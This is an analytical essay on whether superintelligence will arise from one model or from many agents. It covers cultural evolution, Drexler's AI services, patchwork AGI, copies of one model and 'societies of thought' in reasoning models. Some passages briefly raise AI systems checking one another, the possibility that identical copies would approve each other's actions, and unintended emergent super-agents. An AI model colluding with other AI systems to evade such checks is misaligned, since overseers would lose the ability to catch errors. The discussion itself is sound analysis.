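The Polar Inuit, an isolated group in northwest Greenland, offer a better test of human intelligence than sick sailors do. In the 1820s, an epidemic seems to have killed their older and more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors remembered kayaks, bows and fishing spears but could not make them. They could no longer hunt caribou, and they could hunt seals for only part of the year. Their population fell until about 1862, when Inuit from Baffin Island brought the tools back. It then grew. Their brains had not changed in those 40 years, so the decline and recovery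 must have come from changes in what they knew.

Culture can also preserve knowledge that nobody understands. Boyd and colleagues discuss Fijian communities where women avoid certain fish during pregnancy and breastfeeding, which protects them from toxins. The women all observe the same taboos but give quite different reasons for them.

Boyd and colleagues show that imitation does not make a population better off if all it does is save individuals the effort of working things out. Suppose that a useful skill is worth 10 and that the effort of learning it for oneself reduces the benefit to 8. An imitator avoids that effort but may copy something out of date. While imitators are rare, they nearly always copy someone who has learned the skill recently, so they get almost 10 and become more common. They then start copying one another, and their information gets older. Their numbers stop rising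 when only 80% of what they copy is still useful. Imitators then also get 8 on average, so everyone is as well off as if nobody had imitated.

Imitation therefore helps a population only if it makes the population better at producing useful knowledge. Boyd and colleagues suggest three ways it could. People can think for themselves when that is easy and copy when it is hard. They can make small improvements to what they copy. They can also combine the methods of several successful people, even without understanding why those methods work.

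The psychologist Steven Pinker gives more credit to individual reasoning. In *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), he argues that people succeed because they can work out causes and effects and invent new methods within a lifetime, while their prey can evolve new defences only over many generations. He cites an account of Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon who had smoked out an armadillo's burrow but could not find the animal. After they dug several holes in the wrong places, one of them tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it. The others listened for the knot, dug where they heard it and found the armadillo at once.

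Pinker also thinks that cooperation and language were essential, so the two sides differ mainly about how much individuals can work out. Boyd and colleagues give the kayak rudder as an example of invention. In 1824, the Greenland hunter Jens Reimer attached a rudder like those on European ships to a kayak to keep it steady enough to shoot from, but it worked badly. Younger hunters made poor copies and, embarrassed by them, hid them below the waterline, where the rudders turned out to steady the kayak. Others improved the design over the next 50 years. The crucial step was an accident, but it would not have happened without Reimer thinking about the problem.

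The comparison with chimpanzees is harder to interpret than either side suggests. Yudkowsky describes a chimpanzee as a smaller brain that runs the previous generation of software. *Limits to Learning*, by contrast, puts the difference in individual intelligence at "small to none" and explains the apparent gap by the human tendency to imitate. But a comparison between an educated person and a wild chimpanzee changes both the brain and the culture. To separate the two, we need four cases:

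| | Without human culture | With human culture |
|---|---|---|
| **Human brain** | Isolated children do not develop language | Science, cities and Moon landings |
| **Chimpanzee brain** | Simple tools and local traditions | Some words learned from human teachers, but no grammar |

The evidence about isolated children is poor, as Chollet admits, and such children have usually also suffered severe neglect. But if the table is roughly right, human achievements need both a human brain and human culture. Asking what share of the credit each deserves then makes little sense, like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. The tendency to imitate is also a feature of individual brains. In experiments that Boyd and colleagues describe, children who watched an adult open a puzzle box copied every step, including pointless ones, while chimpanzees mostly left those out.

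Boyd and colleagues knew of no convincing case in which another species had gradually built up complex behaviour that individuals could not learn alone. Such a build-up requires animals to learn from others what they cannot invent themselves, and later studies found this ability in other species. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) reports it in chimpanzees, and *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* reports a similar result for bees. Neither species has anything like human technology, so this ability is not enough to produce it.

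As evidence that brains are important, Bostrom cites isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, which have skills far beyond those of other animals even though they are not part of a giant modern society. But he concedes in a footnote that such bands belong to larger groups, which include the earlier generations who taught them. *Superintelligence 5* adds that we would also expect isolated bands to have these skills if humans were merely unusually good at accumulating knowledge, so the example cannot show which explanation is right. The bands are often not very isolated either. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, describe hunter-gatherers as moving often between camps and living with many non-relatives.

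The Polar Inuit are a better example because they really were cut off. They lost important tools and their numbers fell, as the cultural explanation predicts. But they survived for 40 years in the high Arctic with what they had left, which no other primate could have done.

A computer simulation suggests how the two explanations fit together. In *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves*, Miu and Morgan (2020) varied how intelligent the members of a population were and how they learned. The method of learning made little difference on easy tasks. On hard tasks, the best populations consisted of highly intelligent individuals who rarely invented anything and mostly recombined what others already knew. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it gives some reason to think that individual ability matters even when institutions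 are good.

### Whether AI will follow the same pattern

The network scientist Petter Holme questions whether human society is a useful guide to AI. His March 2026 blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, is a friendly response to the *Science* essay by Evans and colleagues, whom he admires. Holme thinks their argument overlooks collective stupidity, the tendency of groups to make people less sensible. Diminishing returns in science also suggest that collective intelligence does not simply increase with size. Collective intelligence and collective stupidity might now be in balance, in which case neither people nor AI agents could get much further. Holme does not claim to know that they are, but he wants researchers to find out before they go ahead, and to stop relying on analogies with human society. He also warns against trusting promises of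 breakthroughs from people with vested interests.

Evans and colleagues give a partial answer in their *Science* essay. They say that a group's performance depends on its size, hierarchy, roles and rules for handling conflict, so not every crowd of agents will be intelligent. They add that AI developers have hardly begun to use what social scientists know about these factors. They would presumably treat collective stupidity as a sign of bad design, which is reasonable, though people have long been trying to design better committees. A better answer to Holme's idea of a balance is that AI systems have recently solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so AI, at least, can get further in some fields.

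A different problem with the argument from history is that people had no alternative. Pinker lists the costs of a large brain, which include the energy it uses, difficult births and a greater risk of injury. Nobody could add neurons to an adult or copy an expert's brain, and, as Yudkowsky notes in the MIRI reply, every child has to start learning from scratch. A rough formula shows why this matters:

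capability of a society = ability of each member × number of members × quality of organisation

If the first factor cannot change, all growth must come from the other two. A farmer who cannot buy land has to increase the harvest through better methods, even if more land would also help. Developers can enlarge, edit and copy an AI model, so all three factors can now change. Past growth through organisation is therefore weak evidence about which factor will matter most.

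The oldest of the three leaps in the *Science* essay counts against the claim that none was an upgrade to individual brains. As evidence for this leap, Evans and colleagues cite the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who found that primate species with larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. The brains of human ancestors also grew over millions of years, and Yudkowsky infers that extra brain must have become more and more valuable. Social life may well have been the reason. If so, the causal claim is true of this leap, but social life produced a better individual brain. Evolution had time to improve brains in this case, but writing and bureaucracy are only about 5,000 years old, which is too recent for brains to have changed much, so societies grew in that period without better brains.

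One argument that intelligence grows through societies still applies to AI. *Limits to Learning* argues that any intelligence needs data from the world to do something new, and that a group can collect this data much faster than an individual. Larger brains still need experiments, but one AI system could run many at once through its copies.

The ability to copy AI helps societies as well as individuals. In the simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, whether knowledge built up over generations depended mainly on how accurately individuals learned from one another. If most individuals already learned from others at the start, social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once accuracy exceeded about 85%, but if most learned alone, the threshold was close to 100%. People rarely copy one another that accurately, whereas a computer can copy a model perfectly.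 However, cultural evolution also needs differences to select from, and the kayak rudder improved because the young hunters copied it badly. A society of identical AI agents would need a source of variety other than copying errors.

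## The case that superintelligence will be assembled from many agents

Some researchers expect superintelligence to consist of many AI systems working together rather than one mind. Each system may be narrow or no smarter than a person. These researchers claim only that a group will reach superintelligence first or with fewer resources, so unlike Chollet, they don't need to deny that a single machine could reach it. They disagree about whether the group would be made up of specialised services, a mixed network of agents with different skills, or copies of one capable model.

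### Comprehensive AI services

The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea of specialised services at length. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, starts from the fact that people value AI systems for what they do, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft. A "service" is the performance of such a task, usually within set limits. The argument is:

1. Advances in AI will gradually allow machines to take over human tasks.
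2. AI research and development consists of human tasks, so machines will gradually take it over too.
3. Automated development can then supply new services on request.
4. Eventually the services, including the service of developing new ones, will cover almost everything people ask for. Together they will have general intelligence, even if no single system does.
5. Each service can exceed human ability at its own task, so the whole can be superintelligent.

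Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services". To see how it could handle a new task, suppose someone wants a system to recognise objects in photographs of Mars. A matching program first looks for an existing service that does something similar, perhaps with photographs of deserts. If none is good enough, a training service adapts the nearest one or trains a new model. If that fails too, automated researchers look for a better design. Each stage is slower and uses more resources than the one before, but can handle a wider range of requests.

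Drexler's favourite example of a safe service is translation. A superhuman translator would need to know a great deal about history, psychology and chemistry, but its task starts when it receives a text and ends when it returns the translation, so it has no reason to plan beyond that. The system that develops translators also has a limited task, which is to deliver a better translator. So a system can know an enormous amount without having goals of unlimited scope.

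Drexler argues that these services would not automatically add up to one big agent, because there is no standard way to combine the aims of several agents into one set of aims. Services can also compete or criticise one another's proposals, and a client who distrusts one can consult its rival. But he accepts that people could build an agent out of services, and that one might emerge without anyone intending it.

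A weaker part of the case is Drexler's expectation that efficiency would keep each system narrow. He argued that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's route, because the extra ability would take too many resources. Since 2019, however, developers have had great success with general models that can translate, write programs and plan. Genewein and colleagues note that the specialists in today's groups of agents are often general models with different instructions. This doesn't refute Drexler's main point, since a general model that translates one text and then stops is still providing a limited service.

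### The patchwork hypothesis

Drexler's services mostly come from deliberate development. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, December 2025) suggests that the first AGI may emerge through a less orderly process, as a "patchwork" of agents that has general intelligence although none of its members does. Superintelligence could later arise in the same way.

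They give the example of a financial report:

1. Agent A receives the request and divides up the work.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D runs code to analyse the trends.
5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

None of the four agents in the example could have produced the report alone. But they differ mainly in their tools, and one agent with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code might have produced all of it. A network is a patchwork in the interesting sense only if its members have different skills, not just different tools.

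A network that can produce one report this way must do the same for a wide enough range of tasks to be generally intelligent. Its agents need a way to find and instruct one another, which shared technical standards such as the Agent2Agent protocol are starting to provide. The network's abilities might then grow slowly, or they might increase suddenly if a better orchestrator gets much more out of existing agents.

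There may not even be an orchestrator, because agents could buy what they need from one another. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues imagine a robot that pays a second robot to do a job near where the second one is. Before accepting, the second robot buys information about where other robots are from an online agent to judge whether the price is fair. Humans could also take part, and the network would still be a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if the agents set the objectives and hired humans only for narrow or physical tasks.

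The economic argument for a patchwork of agents is that the best general model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialist might still cost slightly less. Money would therefore go to many specialised agents and to the software that chooses among them. On this view, AGI is a "state of affairs", like a mature economy, rather than an entity. How soon it arrives depends on the cost of finding, connecting and supervising agents, and the network will stay sparse if that cost stays high.

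A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but nobody would be in charge of testing a patchwork, and it might appear without anyone noticing. Tomašev and colleagues propose to look for these signs, alongside a long list of safeguards for agent markets:

- The network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, in enough fields to count as general intelligence.
- The most capable groups of agents complete increasingly complex tasks.
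- New collaborations produce new kinds of ability at a growing rate.
- Some agents settle into stable clusters that exchange a great deal of information, which the researchers call "intelligence cores".

The first sign is close to a definition of patchwork AGI, while the rest are warnings that it may be near. All of them would be hard to use. To know that no member could have solved a task alone, somebody would have to test every member while owners keep deleting, copying and replacing agents. A stable cluster may also just be a company and its regular suppliers.

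### How the evidence for a patchwork has aged

Tomašev and colleagues based their argument for this hypothesis on the state of AI in 2025. Models could reason at the level of a PhD on some hard problems and still make embarrassing mistakes on easier ones. Most could not reliably complete software tasks that would take a skilled person more than about three hours. If every agent has gaps in its abilities and struggles with long tasks, it makes sense to divide the work.

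The three-hour figure is now out of date. AI systems have rewritten a 500,000-line program, which is a far longer project. Genewein and colleagues give another example of such a project, a single batch of work that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. Such results could come from one agent or from many, so they don't show which arrangement is better. But they weaken the argument that agents must form a patchwork because none of them can keep working for long.

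Current models' skills are still uneven, though less so in programming and mathematics. Genewein and colleagues write that current models struggle to make robust decisions in interactive environments, and that developers are still trying to get models to keep learning after training. These gaps are common to current models, which is a problem for the patchwork hypothesis because a network can cover its members' weaknesses only if those weaknesses differ. An agent that cannot read documents can delegate the task to one that can, but delegation doesn't help if every agent makes poor decisions in unfamiliar situations.

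### Many copies of one model

A patchwork starts with agents below human level. Genewein and colleagues also consider what could happen once there are human-level AGIs. These might form fully automated companies or trade in markets, and might use what they save through specialisation to grow further. The simplest possibility is a large number of copies of one AGI under central direction:

1. Someone builds an AGI.
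2. Anyone who has the model can copy it, so the number of copies depends on the available hardware.
3. With enough computation, there can be millions or billions of copies, each of them much faster than a person.
4. The copies can have the same goals and exchange information very quickly, so a central planner can direct them.
5. Together they outperform large groups of human experts, which makes them an ASI even though each copy is still at human level.

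An ASI has to outdo something like 200,000 years of expert work. A million copies of an AGI working at human speed would put in that much time in 73 days, or in about a week at ten times human speed. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to see how a leap of this size would not take AI from AGI to ASI.

However, equal time does not guarantee equal results. A million people of median ability could not replace 20,000 expert physicists, so the argument is more convincing if the first AGI is already superhuman at research, as it may well be. Extra copies also help little with work that must be done in order, such as a proof in which each step depends on the last.

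The fourth step of the argument relies on an advantage over human organisations. A human manager can deal with only a few people, so large organisations need many layers of management. If each manager has ten subordinates, there are six steps between the head of an organisation and a million workers at the bottom. With 1,000 subordinates each, there are two. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AGI chief executive that could talk to every employee, which would remove the layers. But the chief executive would also have to make sense of what it heard. If a million copies each sent a one-page daily report, somebody would have to read a million pages a day and decide what to do about them. Faster communication doesn't remove this work, although a planner with more computation could do more of it.

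It is also uncertain how much copies can add to one another's abilities. Human groups benefit from working in parallel and from having members with different specialities. Copies can automatically work in parallel, but Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question whether they can also benefit from specialising, perhaps through different instructions and reading material.

Genewein and colleagues also discuss a possible limit on single models that groups might overcome. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, has proposed that models trained on human writing may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts. For example, a model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on knowledge from before Newton, seems very unlikely to work out general relativity. If this limit is real, each copy of a model might stay near human level, but Genewein and colleagues suggest that a large group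 could still reach ASI. That seems plausible if copies can occasionally form new concepts. Otherwise, even a million copies could only recombine existing concepts faster.

### When a group counts as one agent

Most people would call an automated company "it" and a market of agents "they". A theory of group agents developed by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit helps to explain the difference. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* defines an agent as something that has beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the ability to act on both. For example, someone who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen will go there. A company can meet the same conditions, and economists find it hard to explain what firms do without treating them as agents with goals. The pedestrians on a street do not meet these conditions as a group. Neither do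 workers who merely go on strike together, because they coordinate their actions but each still decides individually.

The members of a group agent can want different things, just as employees can disagree bitterly about a company's direction, but the group needs some way to settle which goals it will pursue. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) makes a related distinction between societies and hive-minds. In a team with a planner, an executor and a reviewer, the agents have different jobs but no objectives of their own, so they are not a society. An agent that trades for profit has its own objective and may pursue it at the expense of the market as a whole.

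A group agent also needs consistent beliefs, which are surprisingly hard to get by voting. Suppose that three AI agents assess an application for a loan. The bank's rule is to approve a loan if the applicant has a steady income and manageable debts, and otherwise to refuse it. The agents vote as follows:

| | Steady income? | Manageable debts? | Approve the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | No | No |
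| Agent 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Agent 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each agent applies the rule correctly. Yet the group believes that the applicant meets both conditions and that the bank should refuse the loan, which contradicts the rule. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a court of three judges with the same pattern of votes. In another of their examples, which has three conditions, every employee votes against giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment, even though a majority accepts each of the three reasons for doing so.

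The bank could avoid the contradiction by having the agents vote only on the two conditions and then applying the rule to the results. It would then approve the loan, even though two of the three agents think it should refuse. Or it could count only the votes on the loan and refuse, but then it could not give the majority's views on income and debts as its reasons.

List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers any group that must judge two propositions and whether both are true. No procedure can guarantee consistent and complete group judgements if it accepts any combination of individually consistent views, gives all members equal weight, and decides every proposition by the same rule from the votes on that proposition alone. To be consistent, a group must therefore give up one of these conditions, and it may adopt a view that most of its members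 reject. This is one reason to say that a group can have beliefs of its own.

Memory is important because the linked questions may come up months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and it can't decide sensibly without considering the earlier votes. A group of AI agents would also need a shared record of its decisions and a rule that later decisions must be consistent with earlier ones. An orchestrator can easily provide both, but in a market there is usually no reason to provide them.

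By these standards, most collections of Drexler's services would not be one agent, while a tightly run automated company might be. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) warns that several simple AI systems might also inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has individually.

### Will general models replace the specialists?

A patchwork needs specialists, but a general model could take over their work once it is cheap enough. Suppose a general model costs $1 per task and a specialist costs 10 cents. The specialist saves 90 cents, which may justify the cost of finding it and checking its work. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, if trends continue, the computing cost of a given AI task will fall at least fourfold each year. After five years at that rate, both prices would be about a thousandth of what they were, and the specialist would save less than a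 tenth of a cent. If finding it and checking its work still cost a cent, using the specialist would cost more than it saved.

Defenders of the patchwork can reply that a business might by then buy a thousand times as many tasks, so its total saving would be as large as before and it would have to find the specialist only once. The newest general models may also remain expensive, which leaves room for cheaper alternatives, but those may be smaller or older general models. The patchwork hypothesis depends on agents having different abilities, and so far the economic argument mainly gives a reason to expect them to differ in price. The argument from copies doesn't rely on specialists, so it would be unaffected if they disappeared.

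### Will integrated agents outcompete services?

Drexler's collection of services needs someone to decide what to do next, while an integrated agent can pursue a goal for months, learn from what happens and change its plans without asking. A company or army that used such agents might beat one whose services kept stopping for instructions.

Drexler answers that coordination can itself be a service. Users could deal with a single interface that calls on other services as needed, so they would lose little without a general agent. They would also benefit because engineers can test each part separately and have rival systems check each other for mistakes. He concludes that the practical incentives to build general agents are surprisingly weak.

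But Drexler thinks people will probably build such agents unless someone prevents it, because so many want to and powerful services would make it easier. His more modest prediction is that the services will come first, so general agents will enter a world that already has superintelligent services to help control them. Even this prediction is in some doubt, because developers already sell agents that plan and act over long projects, while AI services are still far from comprehensive. An agent that finishes a user's task and then stops can still count as a service, but the distinction means less as tasks get longer and vaguer. Drexler himself sees no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents.

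### Would a million copies be one mind?

If a million coordinated copies are really one mind, the argument from copies may seem to support the single-mind view. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether seventeen instances of Anthropic's model Claude are one agent or seventeen, and proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. The answer then depends on what the instances are doing. Seventeen instances that share a record and carry out one plan might be a single agent. But if two holidaymakers each send an AI assistant to bid for the same hotel room, the assistants have opposing goals, so they are two agents even if they are copies of the same model.

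The number of agents can also change over time. A developer may copy only the trained model, or also its instructions, or the whole conversation so far, and the copies may then diverge as they have different experiences. Observing their behavior will not always show how many agents there are, because two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

Someone who expects superintelligence to come from many agents can accept that the copies might be one mind, because the capability would still come from more copies and better coordination, without any copy becoming more intelligent. The number of minds matters more for Drexler's hope that AI systems will check one another. Some writers argue that very intelligent agents with the same knowledge and goals would in effect be equivalent, so one would approve whatever another did. Drexler proposes using systems that differ from one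 another, but they would lose some of the common purpose that makes copies easy to coordinate.

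## Do reasoning models contain a society?

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers a question. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The traces often read like a conversation, with questions, objections and changes of mind. If a single model reasons as a group does, making one model more capable and organising many agents better may not be such different routes to superintelligence.

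In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) claim that reasoning models outperform ordinary ones because they simulate an exchange between several perspectives, a "society of thought", and not merely because they think for longer. Two of the team also wrote the *Science* essay on social intelligence, which relies on this study.

The idea that one mind consists of many parts is much older. In the 1980s, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued in *The Society of Mind* that intelligence arises from the interaction of many simple processes, which he called agents. When a child builds a tower of blocks, for instance, one agent finds a block, another grasps it and another puts it in place, but none of them is intelligent. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers later applied Minsky's idea to debates between separate models.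 The perspectives that Kim and colleagues describe all occur within one model, but each has its own expertise and something like a personality, so they resemble people much more than Minsky's agents did.

### Questions and objections in the traces

Kim and colleagues gave six models 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and instruction following. The most informative comparisons are between a reasoning model and an ordinary model built from the same base model. One pair is DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the other is the smaller QwQ-32B and Qwen-2.5-32B. The ordinary models had to write out their reasoning too.

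Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four kinds of conversational behaviour in each trace. The table shows how many more of the reasoning model's traces, in percentage points, contained each behaviour more than once, after adjusting for the problem and the length of the trace.

| Behaviour | Example | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
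| Asking and answering a question | "What if…? Then…" | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Change of perspective | Trying a different approach | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | "No, actually…" | +1.2 | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | "So perhaps both are true if…" | +19.1 | +34.4 |

The small figure for conflict in DeepSeek-R1 fits poorly with the idea of an internal debate. Its traces contained 3.2 conflicts on average, compared with 1.5 for DeepSeek-V3, but they were also much longer. Once Kim and colleagues allow for length, the difference could easily be due to chance. QwQ-32B's traces do contain more conflict than its counterpart's, whereas DeepSeek-R1's differ mainly in having more questions and changes of approach.

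Conversational behaviour was also more common on harder problems. Traces averaged about six conflicts on graduate-level science questions and half a conflict on simple true-or-false expressions. But these counts are not adjusted for trace length, and traces on the problems the judge rated easiest, a set of logical deductions, still averaged about three.

The judge also divided each trace among distinct perspectives, filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire for each perspective and described its expertise. In DeepSeek-R1's trace on a chemistry problem, it found five perspectives, including a sceptical one that checked earlier assumptions and another that recalled similar reactions. It found only one perspective in DeepSeek-V3's trace, which ended in a wrong answer. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a mostly sympathetic commentary, estimates from a chart that reasoning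 models averaged 2.9 perspectives per trace and ordinary models 1.4.

### Can the judge tell speakers apart?

To check the judge, Kim and colleagues removed the speakers' names from transcripts of 1,196 public debates and had it work out who said what. It assigned 82% of the words correctly with two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four. That is well above what random guessing would achieve, about 50% with two speakers and 25% with four, but the judge still made many errors.

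A bigger problem is that every debate had at least two speakers. The test shows that the judge can tell real speakers apart, but not that it would find only one person in the notes of somebody thinking alone. It is likely to find more than one, because its instructions list words such as "wait" and "but" as signs of a new perspective, along with any switch from calculating to checking. A student who adds up a column of figures, says "wait" and adds it up again could count as two people. The judge found seven perspectives in DeepSeek-R1's attempt to rewrite an eight-word sentence.

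A human rater and a second model mostly agreed with the judge's counts of conversational behaviour. But they used the same categories, so their agreement doesn't show that the behaviour is social. The personality scores are even less certain. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* treats them as interesting but not definitive, because Kim and colleagues did less to check them.

### Strengthening one internal feature

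Counting cannot show that conversation helps a model to reason, since something else might cause both the conversation and the better answers. Kim and colleagues therefore intervened inside a small model, with eight billion parameters, that was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained to imitate the larger model's output. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal activity into 32,768 separate features, and chose one that responds to expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!". About two thirds of that feature's activations occur in conversations.

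To strengthen the feature, they changed the model's activity at one layer each time it produced a piece of text:

new activity = old activity + strength × direction of the feature

A negative strength pushes the activity in the opposite direction. They tested the model on 1,024 puzzles from the Countdown game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

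Without any change, the model solved 27.1% of the puzzles. At a strength of +10 it solved 54.8%, and at −10 it solved 23.8%. All four conversational behaviours became more common at +10 and less common at −10.

To test whether strengthening almost any feature would have helped, Kim and colleagues picked 300 conversational features and 300 others at random, and tested each on 16 puzzles. The conversational features did better by only 4.2 percentage points. The surprise feature added 27.7 points to the model's normal score, so most of its effect probably comes from something conversational features don't generally share.

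That something may be rechecking. At +10, the model compared a result with the target nearly six more times per puzzle and switched to a different approach about one more time. In one puzzle, it had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Normally, it wrote one paragraph and used numbers it had not been given. With the feature strengthened, it wrote far more and tried one combination after another, often starting with "wait", until it found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) = 75.

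Extra attempts help a lot in Countdown because answers are easy to check. If the unchanged model could make independent attempts, each with a 27.1% chance of success, and could recognise a correct answer, it would succeed 47% of the time with two attempts and 61% with three. Between two and three attempts would therefore match the strengthened model's 54.8% without any conversation. This is only a rough guide, because attempts within one trace are not independent. But a fair test would let the unchanged model write as much as the strengthened one. Kim and colleagues adjusted for length when they compared conversational behaviour, but 27.1% and 54.8% are unadjusted shares of puzzles solved.

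Reversing the feature made conversation rarer but lowered the score by only 3.3 points. The unchanged model therefore seems to have relied little on conversation, perhaps because its traces contained little of it.

A feature's label can also mislead. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for features that are much more active in reasoning than in other text. They studied six models, including the same distilled one. Inserting a few words into ordinary text increased the activity of 45% to 90% of these features, depending on the model and the data. They examined 248 of the remaining features more closely. For each one, they could activate the feature with text that contained no reasoning, and could rephrase real reasoning so that the feature stayed inactive.

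They did not test the surprise feature, but their results are a reason to doubt that it represents a social event rather than just words like "oh" and "wait". The feature could improve accuracy whatever it represents. When they strengthened three of their own features in another model, accuracy stayed the same or fell, so the gain Kim and colleagues found is unusual.

The same doubt applies to Kim and colleagues' finding that strengthening the surprise feature activated more features related to personality and expertise, as if new characters had joined the discussion. They list one of these features, 26139, under personality as "phrases related to social interaction and community engagement" and again under expertise as mathematical concepts about integers. The two entries show the same activity as each other, both before and after the change. The mathematical description is more plausible,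 because the task was an arithmetic puzzle.

### Training models on dialogue

Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which Kim and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with about three billion parameters each. They used reinforcement learning on Countdown puzzles with this reward:

reward = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × correct format

The training reward scores accuracy and format as 1 or 0 each and gives no credit for conversation. Over 250 training steps, Qwen's accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and its reasoning traces showed more questions and conflicts. Changes of perspective also became more common until about step 160, then less common as the model found answers with fewer of them. Reconciliation hardly increased, so the traces resembled a series of rival attempts more than a discussion that ends in agreement.

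Kim and colleagues report that two personas calling themselves "we" had emerged by step 120. The pronoun is weak evidence of a group, because mathematicians working alone also write "we need to find", a phrase in the first sentence of the trace.

In another experiment, the researchers first trained the models briefly on 500 worked solutions. One version of each model learned from dialogues between two, three or four characters, and another from monologues about the same problems with the same answers. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning. At step 40, the Qwen model trained on dialogues solved about 38% of the puzzles and the one trained on monologues solved 28%, but by the end they were almost equal. The gap lasted longer with Llama, where the dialogue version solved 40% at step 150 and the monologue version 18%.

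The dialogues helped both models learn faster, but they differed from the monologues in content as well as form. The prompt for generating them said that disagreement could be helpful. In one sample, two characters look for numbers that multiply to 14 and have no common factor. One wrongly rules out 2 and 7, the other objects, and the first admits the mistake. The monologue on the same problem never makes the mistake. The dialogues thus taught the models to notice and correct errors, which is useful whether one person does it or two. A better comparison would use monologues that contain the same errors and corrections.

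Kim and colleagues also found that models trained on Countdown dialogues learned a very different task faster, judging whether political claims were true. In this test, they compared these models only with models that had not seen any worked solutions, so training on monologues might have helped just as much.

### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A model may also write a convincing debate without using it to reach its answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) tested four open reasoning models on requests that they had to either answer or refuse. After a model had written the first fifth of its reasoning, different continuations nearly always led to the same decision, so a debate that began after that point would rarely have affected it. Written steps are more likely to matter on a hard Countdown puzzle, because a model can often tell at once whether to refuse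 a request but can hardly solve the puzzle without trying combinations.

A model's good answers don't show how it reached them. An OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, but two months later Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) still put "reasoning" in quotation marks.

It is also unclear how far the findings apply to current models, because Kim and colleagues studied models from 2025 or earlier. According to *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026), recent models differ mainly in how much reasoning they write out, and GPT-6 Astra's traces are short. If so, strong reasoning probably does not require a long written debate, though a short trace could contain a brief one.

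### Why both sides can claim the result

*A closer look at the societies of thought paper* offers three explanations that fit the evidence:

- The model has learned that certain turns of phrase help it to reason, and these happen to resemble conversation.
- The model represents several different reasoners internally, and they really do exchange ideas.
- The model combines competing hypotheses, and the text it produces along the way looks like a conversation.

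Only a model that represents several reasoners would be much like a society. The other explanations are plausible because the text used to train models is full of dialogue, which gives a model a ready-made way to express doubt. The commentary raises the question of whether traces resemble conversation because conversation is the best way to reason or because the training data contains so much of it.

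Anthropic proposes that language models learn from this text to simulate many real and fictional characters. If so, one model could more easily simulate several reasoners, but they would still come from a single system, as a novel's characters come from one author. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the traces show a simulated group or one mind simulating a group.

People who think that intelligence is social can point out that rewarding correct answers alone made conversational behaviour more common, and that the model learned this behaviour from human conversations. People who think that the single system matters most can reply that everything happens inside one model, which its developers train as a unit and reward for the final answer. No voice has private knowledge or a lasting goal, because the same model produces every word and can draw on everything written so far. If the members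 of a society must have their own objectives, these voices are not a society. Researchers also cannot test the voices for collective intelligence by comparing the group with its best member, because no voice can attempt the problem alone.

The study seems to slightly favour the single-system view in forecasts of superintelligence. Bostrom's critics had suggested that one fast system could get the benefits of a varied group by trying different approaches in turn, and reasoning models do something like this. If a model can criticise its own work, the value of criticism alone doesn't justify building separate agents. They would have to contribute something that voices within one model lack, such as different training or access to different information.

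## When does a team of AI agents beat its best member?

The simplest advantage of a team of agents is that a vote can correct many of their errors when they get different questions wrong. Voting doesn't help if they all get the same questions wrong, however many agents there are.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose that eleven agents answer yes-or-no questions, that each is right 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least six agents are, so we add up the chances of exactly 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 correct answers:

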